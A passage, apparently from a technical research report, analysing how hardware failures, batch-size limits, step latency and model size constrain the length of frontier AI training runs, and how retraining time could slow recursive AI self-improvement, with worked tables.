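The assumed failure rate matters even more than the length of the stall. The figure of one failure every 18 minutes is based on the larger of Meta's old A100 clusters, scaled to this size. The failure rate in the paper's own 32,000-GPU job implies one every 50 minutes. At that rate, ordinary 10-minute restarts would already leave 80% of the time for training, and the new system would raise this to 93%. The 44% figure also ignores time spent saving checkpoints and repeating lost work, which would lower it further.

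Losing a copy changes the batch size, so the team checked whether this harms the model. It trained mixture-of-experts models with three billion active weights on 256 GPUs, using 500 billion tokens. In the harshest test, it removed three copies at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more but returned to the level of an undisturbed run. Multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of healthy copies reduced the fluctuations. These results support the method, though no one has made the same comparison over a full-sized run.

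DiLoCo limits the effect of failures in a similar way. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated one failure per chip per year, about six times the rate during Llama 3's training. In the largest simulated cluster, chips did useful work 80% of the time when split into two groups and 99% when split into eight.

Another option, which takes more computation, is to have several groups of chips process the same data, so that if one group fails, the others can still supply the result. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an efficient version of this for systems of up to 600,000 GPUs. This version cut training time by 40 to 50% compared with ordinary duplication, but still required two to three times as much computation as training without duplicates. A lab that could keep its chips productive 80% of the time by other means would do better without it.

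### Silent errors and slow machines

Some faults damage a run without stopping it. A defective chip can produce a wrong number and report no error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that training stresses chips enough to expose defects that factory tests miss. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent corruption, and Google estimated that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

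Training averages the gradients from every copy of the model, so one corrupted gradient changes the weights in all of them, and the other copies can't be used to repair the damage. Any checkpoint saved after the error contains the damage too, so the lab may have to go back to an older one.

Finding the cause of a failure can take much longer than an ordinary recovery. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, in investigations that took from hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped to more than 10 million. ByteDance once needed over eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. Because a few bad servers cause repeated interruptions, Meta now looks for them by running the same training steps several times and checking that the results are identical.

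A slow machine may also fail to trigger an error. Since the other chips have to wait for it, a server that takes 10% longer can make every step 10% longer. This delay increases step time but doesn't reduce effective training time, so a run with 97% effective training time could still lose a lot of time to slow machines.

Meta finds slow GPUs by comparing how long each one spends in group exchanges. The slowest GPU arrives last and waits least, so its time is the shortest. A related method traces hangs by finding the GPU that all the others are waiting for. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time, and each analysis took less than five seconds. This would remove most of the minutes that ByteDance's engineers spent locating faults, but the tests each used only hundreds of GPUs.

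### When more chips make a run longer

For a fixed amount of computation, the number of failures during productive time is about the same on any number of chips. The earlier run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million GPU-hours, so at one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours it has about 1,400 failures. If each takes 10 minutes to fix, the run loses almost 10 days. That adds about 8% to the 116 days of training on 25,000 GPUs, but a third to the 29 days on 100,000 GPUs.

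If nothing failed during recovery, adding chips would still shorten the run slightly. But hardware can also fail while a run is restarting, and the restart then has to begin again. At any given moment, training is under way only if no failure has occurred in the previous *R* minutes. For independent failures, the probability of this is

> effective training time = e^(−R/M)

The cluster's useful speed is proportional to the number of chips times this share. Since *M* is inversely proportional to the number of chips, the speed peaks when *M* = *R*. Once failures come more often than the run can recover from them, adding chips makes the run longer.

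The table applies this to the 10^26-operation run. It assumes perfect scaling apart from failures, one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, and no time lost to saving or repeated work.

| GPUs | Time between failures | No failures | 10-minute recovery | 3-minute recovery | 1-minute recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2 hours | 116 days | 126 days | 119 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 29 | 40 | 32 | 30 |
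| 300,000 | 10 minutes | 9.6 | 26 | 13 | 11 |
| 600,000 | 5 minutes | 4.8 | 36 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| 1.6 million | 1.9 minutes | 1.8 | 375 | 9.0 | 3.1 |

With 10-minute recoveries, the run is shortest on 300,000 GPUs. The best number of GPUs would be 180,000 at Meta's assumed rate of one failure every 18 minutes per 100,000 GPUs, and about 500,000 at the failure rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Three-minute recoveries raise all three numbers by a factor of 3.3.

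Training speed peaks at a smaller number of chips if recovery takes longer on larger clusters, as Meta found, or if speed rises less than proportionally with the number of chips. When bandwidth limits a run and utilization falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of chips, speed peaks when the time between failures is 1.5 times the recovery time. In a step-limited run, extra chips add failures without adding speed, so they always lengthen the run.

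Epoch AI is far more optimistic and argues that failures will not limit AI training in practice. It calculates that failures would become critical, meaning that the time between them would equal the time to save a checkpoint, at about 70 million GPUs with Llama 3's storage, or 560 million with checkpoints in GPU memory. The calculation leaves out restarts, even though Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3 needed about five minutes to recover. If each failure required a five-minute restart of the whole cluster, the run in the table would be shortest on 600,000 GPUs.

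Epoch AI's broader view that failures are an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit still seems right. Nothing in the hardware requires a whole cluster to stop for ten minutes when one chip fails, and Meta's test shows that most of the cluster can resume much sooner. Epoch AI also calculates that a cluster of a million GPUs would need only about 480 spare servers, less than 0.4% of the total, if replacing a broken server took a day.

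Very short runs, however, would require much faster recovery. To keep 90% effective training time on 1.6 million GPUs, the system would have to recover from each failure in about 12 seconds. Meta's system waits 60 seconds before treating a GPU as failed, because a normal step takes about 20 seconds. Half-second steps would allow a much shorter timeout, but the restarted copy of the model would still have to rejoin without delaying the others by more than a few seconds.

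## Choosing model size, data and chips under a deadline

A lab with a deadline can also change the model's size and the amount of training data. A small model trained on a lot of data can reach the same loss as a larger model trained on less, but the two runs can take very different amounts of time.

### The frontier between time and computation

Bergsma and colleagues worked out which combinations of model size and data are on the frontier between time and computation, meaning that no other combination is both faster and cheaper. They started with the usual formula for the loss of a model with N weights after D tokens of training:

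> L = E + a ÷ N^α + c ÷ D^β

As in Schaipp's law, the other letters are constants. In their own runs, α was 0.313 and β was 0.282. Reaching a loss of 2.6 with the least compute takes about 21 tokens per weight. They compared combinations ranging from 150 million weights with 600 tokens per weight to 2.1 billion weights with two tokens per weight.

A larger batch saves steps but needs more data, and computation grows in proportion to data. So

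> total computation = smallest computation × (1 + B/Bcrit)

If the lab has a fixed budget for computation, the largest batch it can afford is

> B = (budget ÷ smallest computation − 1) × Bcrit

Bergsma and colleagues took training time to be proportional to total computation divided by batch size. This assumes that the lab adds chips in proportion to batch size, so the time per step depends only on model size. For a given compute budget, the fastest run therefore uses the largest batch. Choosing the model size that needs the least computation to reach a given loss leaves more of the budget for enlarging the batch. Training a smaller model on more data leaves less of the budget for this, but raises the critical batch size.

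The table applies their exponents and their law for the critical batch size. All figures are relative to the cheapest model, and the last three columns assume extremely large batches.

| Model size | Data | Computation | Critical batch size | Steps | Time, if step time grows with model size | Time, if step time stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 3.6 |
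| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.47 | 0.73 |

A model half the size needs 60% more steps, but each step takes half as long, so the run can be 20% shorter. Shrinking the model to a quarter of its size is too much, because it then needs eleven times as much data.

A model half the compute-optimal size trains faster than the compute-optimal model only if the lab uses more than twice the minimum computation. With 1.5 times the minimum, the half-size model takes 32% longer. With twice the minimum the two take equally long, and with three times the half-size model is 11% faster. A model slightly smaller than compute-optimal shortens training at any budget above the minimum, because the small reduction in size barely increases computation but does raise the critical batch size.

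Bergsma and colleagues found that models with fewer than 20 tokens per weight were never on the frontier under this measure of time. They also point out that a large-batch run should end with more than 20 tokens per weight, because a large batch requires extra data on top of the 20. This matches some of their actual large-batch runs, in which models with 266 million weights and 80 tokens per weight beat models with 610 million weights and 20 tokens per weight on both computation and time.

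The result reverses if a larger model takes no longer per step. Time then depends only on the number of steps, so the last column of the table applies. Doubling the model's size cuts the time by 27%, because a larger model needs less data and therefore fewer steps. Training a large model on little data becomes the fastest choice, although it still uses more computation than the most compute-efficient choice.

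Neither assumption is quite right for a real cluster. Widening a model without adding layers doesn't raise its latency floor, so a lab with enough chips could do this without lengthening the minimum step time. But it would have to spread each copy of the model over more chips, and the calculation leaves out the communication this requires. If a lab has a fixed number of chips and plenty of work for each, its training time is proportional to total computation, so the combination of model size and data that needs the least computation is also the fastest.

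The calculation assumes that the critical batch size does not change with model size. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) supports this for a different type of network, which learns by filling in masked parts of its input. In training runs of 13 billion tokens, loss got worse below a certain number of steps, and that number did not depend on model size. The paper also notes that each GPU can hold fewer examples at once when the model is larger, so the same batch needs more servers.

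### When the lab runs out of new text

A lab that wants to train a small model on more data may not have enough, and then has to repeat the same text. Min (2026) studied this case in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*. She trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion weights repeatedly on the same one billion tokens. For each batch size, up to 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, she tuned the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of passes, then recorded the lowest loss on held-out text.

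The best batch was about 64 sequences, or 262,000 tokens, for all three models. For the largest model, the loss was 3.017 with 16 sequences, 2.977 with 64 and 3.124 with 512. Two published laws for single-pass training put the best batch at 2.9 and 4.7 times this size for the same amount of computation.

Large batches did worse because the models overfitted, meaning they learned details of the training text that don't carry over to new text. With 512 sequences per batch, the training loss eventually fell below that of the 64-sequence run, but the loss on held-out text stayed higher and then began to rise. Min thinks the noise in small batches makes overfitting less likely. The largest model kept improving for 20 passes with batches of 64, and for eight with batches of 512. Models trained with batches of 16 also overfitted, probably because batches that small allow so many steps per pass.

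This is an exception to the finding by Shallue and colleagues that large batches do no harm on new data. The effect may not be universal. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found in small-scale experiments that batches of 1 to 64 examples reached nearly the same lowest loss, and that batch size mainly changed the computation needed to reach it. Min's experiments used real language models and much larger batches, so they are the better guide for a lab.

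Other measures against overfitting can partly replace small-batch noise. Min cut the text into different sequences on every pass, used the same weights for reading and predicting tokens, and applied weight decay to those weights. Together, these changes lowered the largest model's loss to 2.946 with batches of 64 sequences and 3.030 with batches of 512, narrowing the gap from 0.147 to 0.084. For the two smaller models, the best batch size rose to 128 sequences. Larger datasets also tended to allow larger batches.

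She also looked for ways to combine the noise of small batches with the speed of large ones. Adding artificial noise to the gradient made training unstable, and shrinking the batch during the run didn't help. DiLoCo raised accuracy on a sentence-completion test by about 1.7 to 3.1 points but did not consistently lower the loss.

### Fewer chips under the same deadline

With a deadline, the best batch size depends on how many steps fit into the time. Min found that larger batches did best when time was short, because the model saw more text before the deadline. With longer deadlines, the best batch size shrank until it reached the size that was best with unlimited time.

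In one comparison, the largest model reached its lowest loss with a large batch on 64 GPUs when it had time for 8,000 steps, but with a smaller batch on 16 GPUs when it had time for 32,000. The same researcher's other results help explain this. With 64 sequences per batch, eight passes over the data take about 30,500 steps and give a loss of 3.020. With 512 sequences per batch, the loss never fell below 3.030, which it reached after 28 passes and about 13,400 steps. After that, neither more time nor more data parallelism would help the large batch catch up.

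Min also estimated how long a large run would take if the lab repeated its data until the loss almost stopped falling. From her fits, she estimates that a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text would need 214 passes with 1,536 sequences per batch. The resulting 340 million steps, at 2.1 seconds each, would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100 GPUs. Adding more copies of the model would not shorten the run, because each copy would already handle only one sequence per step.

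She presents this figure as an illustration. It extrapolates about 47-fold in model size and more than 3,000-fold in the amount of text, and the batch-size fit uses only 12 points. No lab would train for that long, and a lab with 10 trillion tokens could use a much larger batch and stop after a few passes. But the example shows how a shortage of text could turn a run limited by chips into one limited by time.

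### Using more chips for each step

The lab could still spend extra GPUs on shortening each step, while keeping the batch the same. Engineers usually choose the arrangement that processes the most tokens per GPU. A latency-first arrangement instead gives each GPU as little work as possible and splits each copy of the model among more of them. Min simulated both for a batch of 1,024 sequences, or about 4.2 million tokens, on H100s:

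| Model weights | GPUs, usual arrangement | Step time | GPUs, latency-first | Step time | Increase in GPUs | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 0.60 s | 1,024 | 0.22 s | 8× | 2.7× |
| 8 billion | 512 | 1.00 s | 2,048 | 0.60 s | 4× | 1.7× |
| 32 billion | 2,048 | 1.95 s | 8,192 | 0.70 s | 4× | 2.8× |
| 70 billion | 4,096 | 2.10 s | 32,768 | 0.56 s | 8× | 3.75× |

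For the smallest model, each GPU processes one sequence per step instead of eight. For the largest, each copy of the model is split across 32 GPUs instead of four. At 3.75 times the speed, the 22.6-year run would take six years on about 49,000 GPUs.

Min projected these figures from a formula for step time and did not time the arrangements on a cluster. She took the speeds in the formula from Nvidia's measurements or chose them to match the assumed 2.1-second step. The formula still shows why the gains stop. When a copy of the model handles one sequence at a time, tensor parallelism can divide the arithmetic of each layer, but the simulation confines it to the eight GPUs of a single server. Pipeline stages process the sequence one after another, so they save time only by leaving each GPU with fewer gradients to exchange. Going from 32 to 64 GPUs per copy lengthened the 70-billion-weight model's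 projected step from 0.56 to 0.59 seconds. Systems that connect 72 GPUs with fast links could probably shorten the step further.

Latency-first arrangements may work less well for mixture-of-experts models. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that a larger ordinary network needs more chips but also gives them more arithmetic to do, so communication takes a smaller share of each step and utilization stays fairly stable. Adding experts increases the number of weights to store but not the arithmetic per token, so the chips have less computation to overlap with communication.

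### A run of 10^26 operations

The following run is an illustration with round numbers. It needs 10^26 operations, like the run in the earlier examples. The model uses 10^12 weights for each token, so at six operations per weight it can train on 16.7 trillion tokens. Assume that the lab has that much fresh text. Each chip again performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run therefore needs

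> 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

That comes to 289 days on 10,000 chips, 29 days on 100,000, and 2.9 days on a million.

To keep a large cluster busy, the lab needs a large batch. For this much data, the law from Zhang and colleagues gives a 20% critical batch size of 29 million tokens. The run then processes 20 trillion tokens in about 690,000 steps. If the lab applied the coefficient of 22.91 directly to tokens, as Bergsma and colleagues did, it would get a batch of about 37 million tokens and some 530,000 steps. With the 29-million-token batch, the run looks like this:

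| Chips | Length of run | Step time | Tokens per chip in each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 347 days | 44 seconds | 2,900 |
| 100,000 | 35 days | 4.4 seconds | 290 |
| 1 million | 3.5 days | 0.44 seconds | 29 |

The last row is doubtful. Each of the million chips would process only 29 tokens per step, or about 37 with the larger batch, and roughly 140 chips would have to share every sequence of 4,096 tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's optimistic model puts the minimum for efficient training on H100s at about 25 tokens per chip, which the cluster would barely meet. But in Min's simulation, a model with 70 billion weights needed at least 0.56 seconds per step on H100s, and the model in the last row is 14 times as large. The experiment with very short steps in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* used about 8,000 tokens per GPU.

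Adding chips stops shortening the run once its steps can't get any shorter. Nobody knows the shortest practical step for a model this large, so the next table covers several values. The calculations keep the batch at 29 million tokens and assume that the chips run at full speed until the steps reach their minimum length.

| Shortest possible step | Chips at which the run stops getting faster | Shortest run |
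|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 87,000 | 40 days |
| 2 seconds | 220,000 | 16 days |
| 1 second | 440,000 | 8 days |
| 0.5 seconds | 870,000 | 4 days |
| 0.1 seconds | 4.4 million | 19 hours |

The steps in the *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* experiment took around 2.3 seconds, by the earlier estimate. At that pace, this run would take 18 days, and using more than about 190,000 chips would not shorten it. In practice the speedup from adding chips would taper off gradually, since chips lose efficiency well before step time reaches its minimum.

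### Adjusting the batch to the cluster

A lab that reaches the minimum step time can still finish sooner by enlarging the batch. The extra tokens keep the chips busy and reduce the number of steps. The best batch is the one that just fills the shortest possible step. If the batch is smaller, chips sit idle. If it is larger, the steps get longer and the run wastes more data. Putting this batch size into the trade-off curve gives a simple result:

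> shortest run = (smallest computation ÷ speed of the cluster) + (minimum steps × shortest step)

Adding chips shrinks only the first term. For this run, the critical batch size is five times 29 million, or about 145 million tokens. The minimum number of steps is therefore 16.7 trillion ÷ 145 million, or about 115,000. With a minimum step time of one second, the second term is about 1.3 days.

On 100,000 chips, the best batch for one-second steps is 6.7 million tokens, which needs less than 5% more data than the minimum. The run takes 30 days and is almost entirely chip-limited. On a million chips, the best batch is 67 million tokens, and the run takes 4.2 days but uses 46% more data and computation than the minimum. The two terms are equal at 2.2 million chips, and from there even unlimited chips could only halve the run's length.

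The table shows how the length of the run changes with each assumption. "Best batch" means the batch that fills the shortest step.

| Assumptions | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 29 million tokens, steps of at least 1 second | 347 days | 35 days | 8.0 days |
| Best batch, at least 1 second | 291 | 30 | 4.2 |
| Best batch, at least 5 seconds | 296 | 36 | 9.5 |
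| Best batch, at least 1 second, critical batch size a tenth as large | 303 | 42 | 16 |
| Best batch, at least 1 second, 90% effective training time | 323 | 34 | 4.7 |
| Best batch, at least 1 second, 50% effective training time | 581 | 61 | 8.4 |

Effective training time is the only assumption that makes much difference on 10,000 chips, but on a million chips every assumption matters, especially the critical batch size. A tenth of the assumed critical batch size is about 15 million tokens, close to the plateau that Merrill and colleagues measured for OLMo, although they defined the critical batch size differently. In the five-second case, the best batch for a million chips is 333 million tokens, and the run uses more than three times the minimum amount of data. Few labs would have that much fresh text, and repeating data could make such large batches even less effective.

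The critical batch size could also be larger than assumed, because Zhang and colleagues fitted their law to ordinary networks, and a model with 10^12 active weights would very likely be a mixture of experts. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* argues that the experts often hold more than 90% of the weights and that each sees only a small share of the batch, so most of the model stays in the range where training is easier. But the parts that every token uses still receive the whole batch, and they might limit the batch size.

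Effective training time would probably be lower on a larger cluster. At the earlier rate of one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, a million chips would have a failure every three minutes. Recovering in one minute would leave 72% of the time for training and stretch the 4.2-day run to 5.9 days. Recovering in three minutes would leave 37% and stretch it to 11.5 days.

### Other chips and model sizes

The assumed speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second is in the middle of the range developers report. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives 2.6 × 10^14 per H200 GPU for a mixture-of-experts model, measured in tests on 64 servers after the engineers nearly tripled the speed by changing how they split the model. At that speed, the smallest possible computation would take 44 days on 100,000 chips instead of 29. At the 1.06 × 10^15 reported in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, it would take 11 days.

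The same A.X K1 run used larger batches than the law from Zhang and colleagues gives here. When the developers added GPUs, they raised the batch from 16,384 to 18,432 sequences, or about 75 million tokens. At that batch size, the illustrative run would need 52% more data than the minimum, according to the trade-off curve.

Changing the size of the model would not shorten the run much on any of these clusters. The run has about 17 tokens per weight, close to the ratio that Bergsma and colleagues found to need the least compute. By their exponents, a model half the size would take 4.5 days on a million chips instead of 4.2, even if its shortest step were half a second. A model twice the size would take 4.2 days, even if its shortest step were no longer than one second. On ten million chips, the original model would take 1.6 days, the smaller one 1.4 and the larger one 1.3, so only a lab with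 far more chips than this would have a reason to choose its model's size for speed.

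## How training time limits self-improvement through retraining

A shorter training run produces a model sooner, and the benefit is larger if that model then does AI research. In a retraining loop, AI systems find better training methods, a lab uses them to train a new base model, and that model does the next round of research. Each round has to wait for a training run to finish, however quickly the AI systems work.

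Tom Davidson examined this delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought. He presents the work as a rough note with tentative conclusions. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Davidson asks whether retraining would prevent one or only slow it down.

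### Six doublings instead of five

Davidson measures software progress in doublings of efficiency. After one doubling, a lab can train an equally capable model with half the computation, or a more capable model with the same computation.

He estimates that once AI has fully automated AI research, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. This estimate leaves out training time, as if every improvement took effect immediately.

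He then adds retraining as a second step after the research. To double the overall pace, both steps have to take half as long. The lab uses the first five doublings to make its models more capable, which halves the research time. Each of these models takes as much computation as the one before, so the training run takes just as long. The lab therefore needs a sixth doubling, which it uses to train an equally capable model with half the computation in half the time.

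By this argument, acceleration takes about 20% longer with retraining but still happens. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise speed up very quickly. For example, if one doubling were enough to double the pace without retraining, two would be needed with it.

### The spreadsheet estimates

Davidson also built two simple spreadsheet models. They begin just after a lab has trained the first AI that can fully automate AI research, in a 100-day run that used 10^29 operations. At that point in the models, software progress is already about ten times as fast as it was in 2025.

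In the model without retraining, all the chips from that run do research, and better algorithms take effect immediately. In the model with retraining, half the chips do research and the other half keep training the AI. As the algorithms improve, each new operation adds more to the AI's effective training computation, which determines how productive it is as a researcher.

This total grows slowly at first because the original run was so large. It rises from 10^29 to 1.6 × 10^29 after 60 days, 2.5 × 10^29 after 100 days and 1.3 × 10^30 after 200 days. (Davidson's text describes the last figure as a hundredfold increase, but the number in his table is a 13-fold increase.)

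The next table shows how many months each model takes to reach infinite capability. Davidson uses infinity as a convenient endpoint and expects real progress to hit some limit earlier. The rows also differ somewhat in the initial speed of progress.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
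| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process about three times as long if the first run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs become shorter beforehand or AI improves a lot by other means.

These slowdowns are much larger than the 20% from the theoretical argument, mainly because the two methods start from different situations. In the theoretical argument, labs shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up, so runs are already much shorter than 100 days by the time progress is ten times as fast. In the spreadsheet, research suddenly becomes ten times as fast while training still takes as long as it did in 2025. The spreadsheet is therefore the better guide if automation arrives abruptly, and the theoretical argument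 is better if it arrives gradually.

Part of the slowdown in the spreadsheet comes from taking chips away from research. Davidson says that using only half the chips lengthens the first doubling of cumulative research from about 30 days to about 60. If research speed is proportional to the number of chips, halving them would by itself lengthen the five months in the second row to ten. Ten months is also the result for a 30-day first run, so training time may add very little in that case.

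A real lab might not have to give up so much research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs. Raising that share to 50% would make a run limited by its number of chips five times as fast, but leave 44% less computing for research.

How much this would slow research is an open question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes two possibilities. More researchers might make up for fewer chips by designing and choosing experiments better, or they might still need large experiments to find out which ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence so far inconclusive.

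### Training every model from scratch

Davidson's spreadsheet adds training to an existing model. Ege Erdil, who also co-wrote the study of data movement, made a version in which the lab must train each new model from scratch. Davidson mentions this version but gives no results from it.

Judging by his own numbers, training from scratch would be slower at first. By day 60, each training operation is worth four of the original ones. A lab that started a new model then, with half the chips, would need 50 days to match the original model, finishing on day 110. With continued training, the AI would have 2.5 times its original effective computation by day 100.

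If frontier labs continue pretraining their existing models, as Vladimir Nesov infers, Davidson's version is closer to current practice. But a major change to a network's architecture usually requires new weights, so the biggest discoveries may need a full training run.

### When half the computation takes more than half the time

Davidson's sixth doubling shortens the training run only if half the computation takes half the time. He assumes labs can parallelize training enough for this, and says retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if they can't.

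The assumption holds in a chip-limited run. With the same chips at the same efficiency, halving the operations halves the time.

Halving the number of tokens needed shortens a step-limited run by less than half. Suppose a better method does this, and the lab accepts the same percentage of extra data as before in order to use large batches. If the number of steps grows as roughly the square root of the data, the run needs about 30% fewer steps, and each step processes about 30% fewer tokens. A chip-limited run then takes about half as long, because it has fewer steps and the smaller batches make each step shorter. In a step-limited run, smaller batches don't shorten the steps, so the run is only about 30% shorter. To halve its time, the lab has to cut the tokens to about a quarter.

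If the model stays the same size, a quarter of the tokens means a quarter of the computation, which takes two doublings of efficiency. Davidson's total then rises from six to seven. This is an original calculation, not one of his, and it combines his argument with the batch-size laws. In general, if training time is proportional to computation raised to a power *p*, and software must double N times to double the pace without retraining, then

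> doublings needed with retraining = N + 1/p

The value of *p* depends on how the lab saves computation:

| Type of run | *p* | Extra doublings | Total if N = 5 | Total if N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-limited | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Step-limited, fewer tokens | 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Step-limited, smaller model and fewer tokens, same step time | 0.25 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| The same, with step time proportional to the number of layers | 0.39 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
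| The same, with step time proportional to model size | 0.75 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 2.3 |

In the last three rows, the lab reduces model size and data by the same factor, as compute-optimal training requires. A smaller model helps only if it also shortens each step. The fourth row assumes that smaller models have fewer layers, in line with the models in the Chinchilla study. The last row uses the step-time assumption from Bergsma and colleagues, which is optimistic for a run near its latency limit.

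Faster hardware or better engineering could also shorten the steps. If a lab cut step time by 29% each time the pace of progress doubled, one doubling of token efficiency would be enough to halve the length of the run, and the total would return to six. If it halved the step time, it would need no extra doublings.

Some work suggests that efficiency gains will reduce data as well as model size. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes software progress as getting the same capabilities from less computation and less data. Cunningham and colleagues cite work from 2024 arguing that most algorithmic progress makes better use of data.

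However, the square-root relationship may not apply to new training methods, because researchers measured it by varying the length of training while keeping the method the same. A new method could lower the minimum data and the minimum number of steps by the same percentage, as Muon may do compared with AdamW. The critical batch size would then stay the same, and halving the tokens would halve the steps, as Davidson's argument requires. Nobody has measured which pattern past efficiency gains followed.

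The extra doublings matter more if progress accelerates quickly. The figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) imply that the pace doubles after about 2.6 software doublings, about half of Davidson's estimate. One extra doubling would then add 39% to the total and two would add 78%. The uncertainty is large. The paper averages estimates from three areas of AI research, and in two of them the 90% interval includes values at which progress would slow down.

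### A starting run of 10^29 operations

Davidson's first run would be about a thousand times as large as most of the training runs behind Anthropic's 2026 models. This size matters to his argument only because it strongly affects whether the run is chip-limited.

Davidson's run is five times Epoch AI's limit for efficient three-month runs on H100s, but only a thirtieth of the limit implied by Zhang and colleagues' batch-size law. It is also well below the size at which latency would make it impossible to finish in three months with any number of H100s.

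At 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10^29 operations would train a model with 29 trillion weights on about 580 trillion tokens. The law from Zhang and colleagues gives a 20% critical batch size of about 154 million tokens, so the run would need about 4.5 million steps. To finish in 100 days, it would have to complete each step in 1.9 seconds.

Steps in the *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* experiment took around 2.3 seconds, with a far smaller model. At current step times, Davidson's first run would already be step-limited, so halving its computation would not halve its length. Even with one-second steps, the run would take 52 days. It would also need about 35 million chips at the speed assumed in the worked run, and more than 17 times as much text as DeepSeek-V4-Pro used.

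This estimate extrapolates the batch-size law more than 20,000-fold, so the step count could easily be several times too high or too low. A lab could also use larger batches, but training would then require more data.

The first AI to automate AI research may need much less computation than Davidson assumed. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If models of roughly the same size as those Anthropic used eventually automate the rest, the self-improvement loop could start with much shorter training runs. The run of 10^26 operations in the worked example took as little as 4.2 days on a million chips, so a lab with that many chips would then start well below the 30 days in Davidson's second set of results.

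### Spending efficiency gains on speed

A lab can also shorten its runs by waiting for better algorithms. Chan and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), that software improvements double training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months. That is a little more than sixfold a year. If a lab used the whole gain to train an equally capable model faster, a 100-day run would shrink as follows:

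| Type of run | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-limited | 16 days | 2.5 days |
| Step-limited, fewer tokens | 40 | 16 |
| Step-limited, smaller model and fewer tokens, same step time | 63 | 40 |

If research became ten times as fast, a reduction in training compute that now takes a year to achieve would take about five weeks. The current rate of reduction is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the frontier to tenfold a year for all of training. After a year at those rates, a chip-limited run that now takes 100 days would take 40 or 10 days, respectively.

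Training time has fallen sharply for small models. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

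Frontier labs have generally used their gains to make models more capable. Their training runs grew longer between 2020 and 2025, even as algorithms improved. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer training. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a small-scale experiment with the same approach, in which AI agents tried to raise a small model's test score within a fixed training time. If they made the code faster, they could use the time saved to train on more tokens.

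This choice made sense while research took much longer than training. Davidson puts the gap between frontier models at one to two years and the length of a run at about three months. If a lab does 15 months of research and then trains for three, halving the run shortens the cycle by only 8%. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle becomes 1.5 months of research and three of training, and halving the run shortens it by a third. Labs would then have a much stronger reason to use efficiency gains to shorten runs.

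A lab that shrank its training runs to finish them sooner would lose part of the benefit of some discoveries. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large improvements at high training computation but relatively small ones at low computation. Forethought suggests in a 2026 article that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training computation stopped growing, and considers this a plausible way for an explosion to fail.

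The total room for improvement also matters, because efficiency gains used to shorten training runs don't make the model more capable. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that efficiency could improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16 after AI automates AI research. Shortening a 100-day run to one day would use up a factor of 100 if the run is chip-limited, but a factor of 10,000 if it is step-limited and the lab cuts only the number of training tokens. If the model shrinks too and its steps don't get shorter, the factor is 10^8, which exceeds the low estimate.

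### Delay and the rate of progress

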